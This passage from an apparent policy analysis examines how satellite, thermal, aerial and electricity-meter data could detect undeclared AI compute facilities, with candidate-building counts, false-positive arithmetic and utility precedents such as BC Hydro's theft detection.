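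Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Errors in practice have been smaller. Epoch AI found that its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values it could obtain, and calculates that four out of five estimates of computer power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The agreement with the reference values is partly a result of fitting, because the largest error was higher at first and Epoch AI then used the same data to adjust the model.

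Misidentifying the equipment is a bigger danger. When the group applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which look like cooling towers from above.

Some large sites have hardly any visible cooling. Amazon's standard data center building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI thinks this design will become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. For now, it is an exception to the rule that any site above 10 MW can be recognised by its cooling. Analysts have to recognise these buildings by their generators, their substation or their likeness to other Amazon buildings.

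To convert power into computing power, Epoch AI also needs to know which chips are inside. It usually infers this from the owner's purchases, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. An inspector who finds an undeclared building may not know who owns it. The estimate in megawatts would still be usable, but the estimate in H100e would be less certain because the chips' efficiency would be unknown. Errors in estimating power and chip efficiency matter little if the site's estimated size is far above the reporting threshold. If it is close to the threshold, only a visit could settle whether the owner should have declared the site.

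### Looking for a site nobody has reported

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) is more doubtful about finding unknown sites. It combines a guide to the visible features of data centers with two case studies, and concentrates on facilities of at least 50 to 100 MW. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's catalogue, concludes that satellite photographs work well for following construction at a known site but poorly for identifying data centers from scratch. Even very large data centers may look too generic to identify, and smaller ones can occupy ordinary commercial or industrial buildings with none of the usual features.

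The first case study shows that analysts who know a site's location can use satellite images to check claims about its construction. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. A satellite image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and an August image suggested that the steelwork was still incomplete. The company first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. An inspectorate could use the same method to check a declared construction schedule.

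Construction is also the best time to look inside. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show where the rows of servers will stand, which gives a rough idea of the final capacity. Once the building is in use, there may be little to see except parked cars. This favours comparing images of the same area over months or years and following up on every large new building. This approach would not help find a facility installed in an existing building.

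The features also vary by country. Substations in the Emirates are sometimes indoors because of the heat, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese ones are often indoors too. Most of the patterns in the Federation of American Scientists guide come from American sites, so a classifier trained on American images might do worse in China, where the United States would most want to use it.

A government could afford commercial satellite images of the entire United States, but a research group could not. The images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a single set covering the country would cost about $140 million at the lowest price. A government with its own satellites would not have to pay the commercial price. Clouds can delay the work in rainy regions.

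The Federation of American Scientists report calls automated detection of data centers "primarily conceptual at present", because it would require many training images and because data centers are hard to distinguish from other industrial sites. Yet Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, trained a standard classifier on images from the American Landsat satellites, and Clymer's program followed in 2025. These classifiers are consistent with the report if recognising a data center in a test image is much easier than finding one in a country full of similar roofs. A convincing test would run a program over an entire region where every data center is already on record, and count both the misses and the false positives.

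### What thermal images add

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation from warm surfaces, so it can show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for sites that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips and their cooling run constantly. An office or warehouse warms and cools with the sun and working hours. They rate the method as highly feasible and think it could be ready within a year.

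Much of the public evidence comes from companies that sell the images. SatVu (2025), a thermal imaging company, released a picture with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Chillers, transformers and electrical yards appear warm where the site is active and cool where it is dormant, which an ordinary photograph can't show. But according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the facility draws 700 MW, 70 times the supposed limit for visual detection. The company also knew where to point the satellite. And because heat reveals computing in general, it can't distinguish AI from other uses such as bitcoin mining.

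In an independent investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center, journalists at Amenaza Roboto used 25 years of Landsat temperature data to study a data center with a maximum capacity of 12 MW. They found that it had created a heat island, an area warmer than its surroundings. This suggests that even a coarse public satellite can detect the heat from a site near the 10 MW limit. But the journalists already knew the site was a data center, and comparing it with the land around it doesn't show that an analyst could distinguish it from another large building.

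A larger study, *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026), examined satellite measurements of land surface temperature around AI data centers from 2004 to 2024 and reported an average rise of 2°C. According to Fortune (2026), independent researchers objected that much of the increase comes from putting any building on empty or vegetated land. The blogger Andy Masley argues that the satellites recorded the temperature of the buildings themselves, which would be hot whatever they were used for, and that the land around them did not warm.

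If the critics are right, a new warehouse would cause much of the same rise in surface temperature as a new data center, so the rise would be of little use for finding data centers. The daily pattern that Scher and Thiergart propose could still work, because a warehouse cools at night while a running chiller does not. A satellite would have to pass over the same place at least once by day and once by night to observe this pattern. Landsat satellites normally record land in daylight, at about the same hour of the morning, so their standard images can't show it.

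Small facilities are also hard to see with thermal cameras because the cameras have coarse resolution. The table gives the approximate number of pixels a facility would cover in different kinds of image, counting only the computers' floor space or, at the smallest size, the container.

| Type of image | 10,000 H100e (2,000 m²) | 1,000 H100e (200 m²) | 100 H100e (container, 29 m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
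| Landsat thermal, 100 m pixels | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Landsat thermal after processing, 30 m | 2 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| SatVu thermal, 3.5 m | 160 | 16 | 2 |
| Free Sentinel-2 photograph, 10 m | 20 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Commercial photograph, 0.5 m | 8,000 | 800 | 120 |

If a facility is smaller than a pixel, its heat blends with the heat from everything else in that pixel. Spread over one 100-metre Landsat pixel, 10 MW of heat is 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as strong midday sunlight. A 1 MW facility would add 100 watts per square metre, and a 100 kW facility only 10. These figures overstate the signal a satellite can detect, because it measures surface temperature and cooling systems carry much of the heat away as warm air or water vapour.

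With 3.5-metre pixels, a container of 100 H100e could still appear in a thermal image as a warm spot of two or three pixels. But the condensers of a supermarket's freezers could look the same, and they also run day and night. As in ordinary photographs, a small site can be visible at a resolution that is still too coarse to identify it.

SatVu launched another satellite with this resolution, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, the satellite's images should show useful details of data centers, but the report lists the subject under future research. A good test would compare data centers with warehouses, hospitals and cold stores of the same size, at night, without telling the analysts which was which. Until someone publishes such a test, the evidence better supports using thermal imagery to check whether a suspected site is running than to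 find one.

### What aircraft add

Aircraft and drones fly much lower than satellites, so their cameras can show details of a few centimetres. They can also photograph a building from the side, which may reveal vents, cables and equipment under a roof overhang. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to find out when a data center started operating and exactly what kind of cooling and power equipment it has.

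In the spring of 2025, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but photographs from a single specially commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, a commercial satellite image could also have revealed the violation. The turbines are large, and the site was already known.

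Closer pictures from aircraft help find an undeclared facility only if it looks unusual from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten rate aerial surveillance as partly effective at 1,000 H100e, where they expect satellites to fail, and as ineffective at 100 H100e. Those ratings assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. A side view might show that a building has far more cooling than its few windows and parking spaces would suggest, but it would reveal much less about a container with two air conditioners.

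Foreign aircraft also need a state's permission to enter its airspace, whereas satellites can pass overhead without it because states have no legal authority over outer space. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this weakens aerial surveillance most against states, which are the most likely owners of large hidden facilities. A refusal would be weak evidence of a hidden facility, because governments have many ordinary military reasons to keep foreign cameras out of their airspace.

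## How many ordinary buildings must a search rule out?

To conclude that a country has no hidden site, inspectors must rule out every candidate, meaning any ordinary building they cannot yet tell apart from a compute facility. Excluding data centers and cryptocurrency mines, the United States has about fifty candidates for a site of 100,000 H100e and close to a million for a site of 16 H100e.

### Counting data centers

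The most obvious buildings to rule out are data centers that serve websites, banks and streaming services. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimates that, counting cooling, 110 to 225 data centers worldwide have a total power capacity above 100 MW, 335 to 1,325 are above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW. Pilz and Heim give each range a 70% chance of containing the true figure. Probably only a small fraction of the large sites held a substantial AI cluster at the time.

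For the largest sites, Pilz and Heim added up what the big technology companies had reported and checked the result against the industry's total electricity use. The count of small sites is much less certain, because companies that rent out data center space appear in industry directories, but firms that run servers for their own use often are not listed anywhere. The industry totals they cite for comparison range from just under 5,000 sites to an implied 21,000.

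Koopmanschap and Barten give no figure for the number of sites above 1 MW, the scale of 1,000 H100e, but conclude that it must lie between 1,325 and 30,000. The lower end could be 335, because that is the bottom of the range for sites above 10 MW. If the count rises by the same factor with each tenfold drop in size, there would be about 3,000 sites above 1 MW.

Newer figures suggest that the 2023 estimates for large sites are now too low. *So much for green AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a Harvard study of 403 American data centers belonging to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Pilz and Heim say that hyperscalers' sites usually exceed 10 MW. If most of the 403 do, the United States alone has more sites of that size than the low end of the 2023 range for the whole world.

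The United States may get a better count of its data centers. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 MW or more, with about 1,400 respondents. For a voluntary pilot survey in March, EIA (2026) had identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. Inspectors could use a full list to rule out known data centers, but it would not help with sites below 1 MW.

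Any count also depends on what qualifies as a data center. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* notes that some analysts count only those that fill a whole building. Parshall finds from a 2018 federal survey that about 116,000 US commercial buildings contain a data center room, nearly four times Pilz and Heim's upper estimate for the world. Both figures can be right if most of those rooms use less than 100 kW. But a search would have to cover such rooms if the reporting threshold were 16 H100e, which draw about 26 kW with cooling. A hospital could reach that threshold with two AI servers in its server room, where people expect to see servers.

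The counts are weakest for China. Pilz and Heim guess that it has about 20% of the world's data centers, or 2,000 to 6,000 of those above 0.1 MW, but they relied on public data that mainly cover the United States and Europe, and they expect to have missed many Chinese sites. Some of the buildings in China that resemble AI facilities are also hidden. After the government banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, China's share of worldwide Bitcoin mining appeared to fall to almost nothing in August but was 22% in September, according to Cambridge University figures that Parshall cites. A foreign government looking for secret AI facilities in China could therefore spend much of its effort investigating secret Bitcoin mines.

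### Other buildings that resemble a compute facility

Many buildings other than data centers also use a lot of electricity around the clock and must shed heat. Koopmanschap and Barten list the main ones by size. At 10 MW they include metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses. At 1 MW they include individual hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, refrigerated warehouses, and telephone exchanges. At 100 kW, almost any mid-size business with refrigeration or night-time operations could fit this description.

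Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to AI compute facilities, because they are also buildings or containers full of chips that run day and night. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) identified 137 of them. The agency could establish the maximum power use of 101, which totaled 10,275 MW, an average of about 100 MW each. (Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this total to all 137.) It had both a location and a capacity for only 52.

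EIA compiled its list from trade publications, company reports, news articles, internet searches and mining companies' answers to members of Congress. Small mines are hard to pick out among millions of electricity customers. Owners also often move their machines to wherever power is cheaper, so a list of mines can go out of date quickly. EIA obtained emergency permission for a mandatory survey in January 2024 but later discontinued it.

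The table compares the number of data centers worldwide with the number of other American sites that use at least about as much electricity as a facility of each size. The American figures come from Parshall, who leaves out data centers and mines, assuming that an agreement would require their owners to declare them. EIA's experience suggests that a government would have to work hard to make that assumption true for mines.

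| Facility | Average load with cooling | Other US sites with a similar or larger load | Data centers worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 160 MW | About 50 (above 150 MW) | 110–225 (above 100 MW) |
| 10,000 H100e | 16 MW | About 700 (above 16 MW) | 335–1,325 (above 10 MW) |
| 1,000 H100e | 1.6 MW | Up to 21,000 (above 1 MW) | Perhaps 3,000 (above 1 MW) |
| 100 H100e | 160 kW | Up to 235,000 (above 128 kW) | 10,000–30,000 (above 0.1 MW) |
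| 16 H100e | 26 kW | 943,000 (above 25 kW) | No estimate |

The figures of 700 and 21,000 follow from the numbers of inspections Parshall calculates for different cases. The largest building in the federal survey is 13 MW, so Parshall had to estimate the number of larger sites from industry data. This makes the top two rows less certain than the bottom one.

The bottom row counts only commercial buildings. The survey sampled 6,436 of the country's 5.9 million, and Parshall calculates that 943,000, or 16%, use more than 25 kilowatts on average, with a standard error of 39,000. Including homes would add little to the count, because so few use that much. Many of the 943,000 buildings use far more than a 16-chip site would, but they remain candidates because such a site could be inside one and share its meter.

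A realistic list of American candidates for a site of 100 H100e would have about 200,000 entries, which is far too many to visit one by one. Koopmanschap and Barten write that millions of ordinary customers in the United States resemble a 100-kilowatt site, but this is too high according to Parshall's figures. Fewer than a million commercial buildings reach even a quarter of that load. Counting electricity accounts instead of buildings, and including industry, raises the total only to 1.22 million.

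### Why most flagged buildings would be innocent

Suppose inspectors had a test that flags 95% of hidden facilities and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings. These rates are invented, and no published method is known to achieve them. Suppose also that 100 of the 943,000 buildings are hidden sites of 16 H100e each. The figure of 100 is invented too, but it is close to the 131 sites of this size that Parshall estimates a violator would need for a two-year training run of 10^26 FLOP.

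The test would flag 95 of the 100 hidden sites and 1% of the 942,900 ordinary buildings, or 9,429 of them. It would classify 99% of buildings correctly, but only about one flag in 100 would be real because hidden sites are so rare.

The same test would work much better on a short list. With one hidden site among 1,000 large candidates, it would wrongly flag about ten buildings and probably flag the hidden site too. About one flag in 11 or 12 would be real, and inspectors could visit every flagged building within weeks.

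Both results follow from a form of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

odds that a flagged building is real = odds before the test × detection rate ÷ false positive rate

The test multiplies the odds by 95 ÷ 1, or 95. In the first case, they start at about 1 to 9,429 and end at about 1 to 99. In the second, they start at 1 to 999 and end at about 1 to 10.5.

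How serious this is depends on who is searching. An American regulator could follow up all 9,500 flags, since that is about a third of the roughly 30,000 inspections that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, carries out each year. An international inspectorate with the right to a handful of challenge inspections could check only a few of them. A rival state with no right to visit would have thousands of addresses, each with only a 1% chance of being an undeclared facility.

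Electricity companies looking for stolen power get much better results. According to Parshall, the Spanish company Endesa found theft in about 71,000 of roughly 428,000 inspections in 2024, or one in six. CenterPoint, in Texas, confirms theft in 50 to 60% of its field visits. But electricity theft is common, and an equally accurate test would succeed far less often if only 100 cases existed nationwide.

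For half the flags in the first example to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, or one building in 10,000. Even demonstrating a rate that low would be difficult. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would have to run the test on about 30,000 ordinary buildings without a single false alarm.

Continuous monitoring makes the requirement even stricter, because every hour or day brings another chance of a false alarm. Parshall tested detectors on recordings from electricity lines, setting many of them to raise about one false alarm a day. The United States has about 200,000 feeders, the lines that carry power from substations to neighbourhoods. One false alarm a day on each feeder would total six million a month. Cutting that to one a month nationwide would require a false-alarm rate millions of times lower, and Parshall acknowledges that no test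 could check such a rate directly.

### What a second signal adds

Inspectors could apply a second test to the buildings that the first one flagged. If it has the same error rates and is independent of the first, it would flag about 90 of the 95 real sites but only 94 of the 9,429 ordinary buildings. About half of the 184 buildings still flagged would be real sites. However, the search would miss ten of the 100 hidden sites instead of five, because both tests must flag a site for inspectors to find it.

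Inspectors could instead investigate any building that either test flagged. They would then miss fewer than one hidden site in 100, but would have nearly 19,000 false leads. This approach suits inspectors who can make many visits and must not miss a site. If they can make only a few visits, it is better to investigate only the buildings that both tests flagged.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite or aerial images with electricity records. They argue that a facility that looks like an ordinary building may use an unusual amount of power, and that one using an ordinary amount may look unusual. They describe the two sources as independent, but they offer no measurements to support this, and there is good reason to doubt it.

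Two tests are independent if an innocent building that fails the first is no more likely than other innocent buildings to fail the second. A refrigerated warehouse would probably fail both, because removing heat around the clock requires large outdoor cooling units, uses electricity day and night, and keeps the condensers warm after dark. If just one in ten of the innocent buildings that failed the first test also failed the second, 943 would remain instead of 94, and only about one flag in 11 would be real.

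Measurements at the California Institute of Technology show that independence can easily fail. Parshall counted how often the electricity use of neighbouring campus buildings jumped within two seconds of each other. There were 1,773 such coincidences in a week, compared with the 995 expected if the buildings were independent. These counts compare pairs of electricity meters, so they don't show how often images and electricity records would be wrong about the same building. Nobody appears to have measured that, but a researcher could by running both tests on the same few thousand ordinary buildings.

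Besides having no conspicuous cooling equipment, small facilities draw less power and, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, employ fewer people and leave fewer public traces. Images, electricity data and documents therefore all become less useful as facilities get smaller.

This matters even if the tests' errors are otherwise independent. Suppose each test finds only 30% of very small sites and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings. Together they would flag nine of the 100 hidden sites and 94 ordinary buildings, and the second test would lose most of its benefit.

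Images or electricity data would be better paired with evidence that doesn't depend on heat or power. Baker and colleagues suggest using records from companies that supply data centers, which need many specialised parts besides chips. The operator of a refrigerated warehouse has no reason to order high-speed network switches, so these records could rule the warehouse out even if every other test had flagged it. Baker and colleagues also expect images and public information to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. An inspection is a second test with almost no false positives, because an inspector inside the building can see whether it holds servers or freezers.

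### How the two difficulties multiply

As the reporting threshold falls, the number of candidates rises and each candidate becomes harder to tell apart from a real facility. Koopmanschap and Barten name both effects. They multiply, as this formula shows:

false leads per hidden site found = (ordinary candidates × false positive rate) ÷ (hidden sites × detection rate)

The next table applies it to one hidden site, using the US candidate counts for 10,000 and 1,000 H100e and, again, invented error rates.

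| Quality of the test | 700 candidates | 21,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 7 | 221 |
| Finds 50%, wrongly flags 10% | 140 | 4,200 |

The longer list by itself makes the search 30 times harder and the weaker test makes it 19 times harder, so together they make it 570 times harder.

The two problems call for different solutions. A register of data centers, mines and other large electricity users shortens the list of candidates, while sharper images or better analysis of electricity data can improve the test. The expected number of false positives is the number of ordinary buildings on the list times the false positive rate, so halving the list helps as much as halving the rate and may well be cheaper.

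Splitting a training run over many small sites also makes hidden sites more common among the candidates. By Parshall's estimate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need one site of 2,048 chips or about 131 sites of 16. The single large site would draw 3.3 MW, and between 700 and 21,000 American sites use at least that much. If the run were split over 131 sites, about one in 7,200 of the 943,000 candidates would be a hidden site. The larger number of hidden sites could therefore make up for much of the growth in candidates, though not for the weaker signatures. But a violator who only wants to run a copied model, or retrain an old one, may need just one small site, and the search would then have to find that one site among all the candidates.

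## Can electricity data reveal a facility too small to recognise from above?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a site of 100 H100e, whose computers draw about 100 kW, has no power signature that distinguishes it from ordinary customers. Parshall, however, concludes that a site about a sixth of that size, with 16 chips and a load of 26 kW including cooling, is easy to pick out if it has its own electricity meter.

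They disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Koopmanschap and Barten look for a large load that hardly changes between day and night, and point out that many ordinary businesses also have one, but they don't count how many customers do. Parshall measured how flat the loads of ordinary buildings are, and found very few that resemble a compute site.

They also assume different access to data. Parshall assumes that a government is searching its own territory with records it can trust, while Koopmanschap and Barten have international agreements in mind. If nobody is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten expect power monitoring to work at 100,000 H100e, partly work at 10,000 and 1,000, and fail at 100. If the owner is hiding it, they expect monitoring to work only partly at 100,000 and fail at the three smaller sizes.

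### From the power plant to the meter

American power plants feed three large grids, in the east, the west and Texas. High-voltage transmission lines carry the power to substations, where transformers lower the voltage. Feeders run from the last of these, the distribution substations, to neighbourhoods. A typical feeder carries about 6 MW on three wires, or 2 MW on each. Smaller transformers near the customers lower the voltage again, and a meter at each property records how much electricity the customer uses.

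The power divides among more and more lines along the way, so the same load is a larger share of the total the closer it is to the customer. Parshall gives these figures for a site of 16 chips:

| Point on the grid | Typical size | Share taken by a 26 kW site |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission line (115 kilovolts) | Tens of MW | About 0.1% |
| Distribution substation | 10–100 MW | 0.03–0.3% |
| One wire of a feeder | About 2 MW at peak | About 1% at peak, 3–5% at the daytime minimum |
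| Transformer for a few homes | 25–50 kW | Half to more than all |
| The site's own meter | 26 kW | All |

The feeder figures apply if the whole site draws from one of the three wires. An owner who spread the load evenly would add only about 0.4% to each wire's load at peak.

Much of the necessary equipment is already in place. Feeders generally have a monitor where they leave the substation, in the device that cuts power after a fault. About 85% of American commercial meters are smart meters, which record electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour and send the readings to the utility. Those readings are enough to calculate a customer's average load and load factor, which the two main tests use.

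### Average load and load factor

Average load is enough to rule out homes. An American household averages 1.2 kW, or about 880 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month, while a site with 16 chips would use about 19,000 kWh. Running one at home could also overload a transformer shared with neighbours. Parshall therefore considers only commercial and industrial customers.

Among those, the average load is a poor guide, because some 943,000 commercial buildings use at least as much as the site would. The load factor is more informative. It is the average load divided by the highest load in the same period:

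load factor = average load ÷ peak load

An office that averages 26 kW might draw 52 kW on a busy afternoon and very little at night. Its load factor would be 0.5, which Parshall considers typical of a business. A compute site with the same average load draws close to 26 kW all the time, so its load factor is near 1. The two customers would use the same amount of electricity each month, but an analyst could easily tell them apart using 15-minute readings.

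Parshall used a public collection of meter readings to calculate load factors for 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kW. Only six of them, or 0.8%, had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share applied to all 943,000 candidates, about 7,100 buildings would have a load that flat. An American regulator could visit them all, since OSHA carries out about four times as many inspections each year.

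Six buildings are a small basis for a national estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 0.3% to 1.6%, or 2,600 to 15,400 buildings. A more serious problem is that the 796 buildings were not a random sample. Most were university and public buildings, so the collection probably contains few of the cold stores, supermarkets and telephone exchanges that Koopmanschap and Barten have in mind. If 5% of all candidates had equally flat loads, inspectors would have to consider 47,000 buildings.

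Parshall also checked a simulation of the country's commercial buildings and found practically none with such a flat load. This is weak support, because the simulation relies on standard daily schedules and would produce few flat loads even if real buildings had many. A utility could provide better evidence by calculating the load factor of every commercial customer in its area and sorting the results by type of business. It could then dismiss many false leads, because a flat load is normal for a cold store but would be strange for a furniture shop.

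The 0.9 cutoff could also miss some real sites. Cooling accounts for nearly 10 of the 26 kW, and it draws more power in hot weather. If it drew 30% more than its monthly average on the hottest afternoon, the site's load factor would fall to about 0.9 even if the chips ran nonstop. A lower cutoff would catch such sites but flag more ordinary buildings.

A violator could deliberately lower the load factor by running the chips only during business hours. Parshall points out that running them half the time halves the useful number of chips, so the violator would need twice as many sites to finish on schedule. It would be cheaper to run 26 kW of electric heaters for one hour a month, which would double the peak and halve the load factor for a few dollars' worth of electricity. The full set of readings would still show a flat load for the rest of the month, so to catch this, a search would have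 to examine the daily pattern as well as the load factor.

### Finding power that no meter records

Both tests depend on the customer's meter. Someone who bypasses the meter, or alters it, can escape them. Utilities look for this kind of theft with an energy balance, which compares the power entering a line with the total that customers' meters record:

missing power = power entering the line − power on customers' meters − expected losses

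Suppose a feeder carries 6,000 kW, its customers' meters add up to 5,790 kW, and the wires and transformers should lose 3%, or 180 kW, as heat. The remaining 30 kW is going somewhere without a working meter. To notice a missing 26 kW this way, the utility would have to know the normal losses to within about 14%. A sudden change in the missing power is easier to look for, because a constant error in the estimated losses doesn't affect the size of the change.

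Parshall used recordings from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to estimate how well this could work. One campus substation meter measures a load of about 1 MW. During the day, ordinary equipment switching on and off caused jumps of 30 to 53 kW at this meter, which could hide the 26 kW jump of a compute site starting up. At night, the jump would be seven to eight times the typical background noise. Subtracting the readings of meters further down the line left noise of 3.6 to 5.3 kW, so a 26 kW jump would be five to seven times the noise even in the daytime.

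The main difficulty comes from all the other equipment on the line, not from the accuracy of the meters. Two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load.

This test included no AI servers, and the comparison is with typical noise rather than the largest disturbances, which are more of a problem. In an appendix that Parshall produced with AI, the power left over after the subtraction, averaged over a minute or two, still jumped by 19 to 24 kW about once a day, nearly as much as the compute site's power draw. The method would also miss a site that was already running when monitoring began, until the site stopped or restarted.

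An ordinary feeder would be harder to monitor than the campus. The Caltech meters take a reading every second, while a utility may have to combine 15-minute or hourly readings from more than a thousand customers' meters, whose clocks don't quite agree. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the smallest hidden load an energy balance can find on a utility's feeder.

An energy balance also cannot find a site whose owner pays for its power, because the site's load appears both in the power entering the line and in the customers' total, so it cancels out. The owner can therefore either pay for power, which exposes the site to the load factor test, or steal it, which exposes the site to the energy balance.

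### What utilities have already found

The largest precedent is a search for stolen electricity in the Canadian province of British Columbia. *Letter from Greg Reimer* (Reimer, 2016), an open letter from an executive of the public utility BC Hydro, puts theft by indoor cannabis growers at 500 gigawatt-hours a year in 2006 and 850 a few years later. The higher figure averages 97 MW, enough to run and cool about 60,000 H100s. Parshall estimates from police records that there were around 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing some 20 to 40 kW, about as much as 16 AI chips.

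BC Hydro gave smart meters to nearly all its customers and used about 9,000 measuring devices on its lines for energy balancing. The data showed which areas had unpaid use, and crews then searched those areas for wires that bypassed the meters, according to the Invermere Valley Echo. BC Hydro's *Smart Metering program*, a fact sheet on the results, credits the smart meters with cutting theft by more than 80%, against a target of 75%. The savings paid for the theft detection part of the programme within a year.

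These figures come from a company that had to justify a $930 million budget. Adrian Dix, an opposition politician, accused it of inventing the theft estimates to make its case. Reimer replied that the 2006 estimate used three independent methods and that a university study confirmed the scale of the problem.

Even if the figures are right, BC Hydro did not necessarily find 80% of the sites, because some growers may have started paying for their power or moved elsewhere. Reimer told the Invermere Valley Echo that the programme had increased "voluntary compliance, or people not stealing". A police officer quoted by The Tyee (2018) also said that smart meters had made power harder to steal. Energy balancing across whole feeders can't explain most of the improvement, because BC Hydro reports cited by Parshall date the method to about 2015, and theft had been falling since 2012. Smart meters,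 other analysis of their data and field inspections must have caused much of the earlier decline.

The case shows that a utility can search for loads of this size across a territory with nearly two million meters, and that thousands of such loads can go unnoticed for years if nobody looks systematically.

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District, in California, looked for cannabis growers among customers who paid their bills. In 2014 it considered homes suspicious if they used more than 7,000 kWh a month. By 2023 the threshold had fallen to 2,800 kWh, an average of 3.8 kW. The utility sent police more than 33,000 tips over a decade, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued the utility and the city in 2022.

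Many innocent homes exceed the lower limit. The utility's analysts admitted that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain such high use, and one analyst had personally used 3,500 kWh in the previous month. Sheriff's deputies went to the home of a resident who used extra electricity because of a spinal injury, and threatened to arrest the resident for refusing a search. EFF also presented evidence that the programme targeted Asian customers.

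The court ordered the programme to end. It ruled that repeatedly searching the records of whole neighbourhoods, without evidence of a particular crime, was not an investigation and broke a state privacy law. According to EFF, the judge dismissed a separate claim under the search and seizure clause of California's constitution.

A search for AI chips could avoid some of these false accusations. A site with 16 chips uses nearly seven times Sacramento's final limit, and almost three times the original one, so the search could ignore nearly all homes. It would concentrate on businesses, which have weaker constitutional protection. But the ruling suggests that a utility cannot hand over customers' records just because an authority would find them useful. A law that set a reporting threshold for AI chips would probably also have to authorise searches of electricity data.

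Parshall lists several other cases. Malaysia's national utility used smart meters to find 5,133 electricity thefts between 2021 and 2025. In Russia, inspectors are likely to visit a flat that uses more than 30 to 40% of its building's electricity. In 2018, a utility in Chelan County, Washington, found cryptocurrency mines in homes by looking for sustained increases in electricity use.

Chelan County is a closer parallel than the thefts because most of the miners there paid for their power. They still stood out because they ran a business load on household connections. A compute site that had a commercial meter and paid its bills on time would give the utility no commercial reason to investigate. These precedents show that utilities can find hidden loads of similar or smaller size when they have a reason to look. They are weaker evidence that anyone could pick out a paying compute site among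 other businesses. That still depends on how rare flat loads are.

### Recognising the rhythm of training

A flat load doesn't show what a building's computers are doing, or even that it contains any. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a way to recognise training. In conventional training, the chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results, so the facility's load rises and falls about once a second. The timing drifts as chips overheat or connections slow down, so the paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a signal as its frequency changes.

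In simulated five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of training runs whose operator made no attempt to hide them. It raised a false alarm in 1% of recordings where the facility was mainly answering users' requests. Varying the amount of work between exchanges was the most effective disguise, hiding the training in up to 73% of recordings. Over a full day, the method still caught 87% of the disguised runs. In a small experiment, training a model equally well with this disguise took 93% more computing.

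The method is better suited to checking a known facility than to searching a country. It needs at least two readings a second, while an ordinary smart meter stores one every 15 minutes. Other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger false detections, and a battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the signal. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real facility.

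The method may also need adjusting for small sites. It looks for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but the training jobs that Parshall examined, which ran on 8 or 16 H100s, had cycles of 10 to 16 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues note that inspectors could search for slower cycles by analysing longer stretches of the recording.

### Where electricity data stop helping

A site that generates its own power doesn't appear in grid data. Koopmanschap and Barten consider self-generation fairly easy at any size, and note that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own electricity could make it look normal. The fuel supply would leave other evidence. At typical efficiency, a diesel generator supplying 26 kW burns about 190 litres a day, so it would need deliveries of around 1,300 litres a week. A generator on the gas network would instead raise the site's gas bill.

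Foreign governments are harder to monitor because they can falsify the records that a domestic search relies on. A private violator who tampers with one meter creates a mismatch with the feeder's reading, but a government that controls the utility can alter both readings or report the missing power as ordinary losses. On the 6,000 kW feeder described above, an extra 26 kW would raise reported losses from 3% to about 3.4%, and a foreign analyst who obtained the records would have little reason to question the increase. International inspectors could install their own monitors, but the United States alone has about 200,000 feeders, and the inspectors would still have to compare their readings with customers' meters that the government controls.

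Even a government with full access to accurate records has difficulty finding a compute site hidden behind the meter of a larger customer (the host). Suppose a factory averages 130 kW and peaks at 260 kW. If it hosts a 26 kW compute site, its average rises to 156 kW and its peak to 286 kW. Its load factor rises only from 0.50 to 0.55, which is still ordinary for a business. The energy balance doesn't reveal the site either, because the factory pays for all the power.

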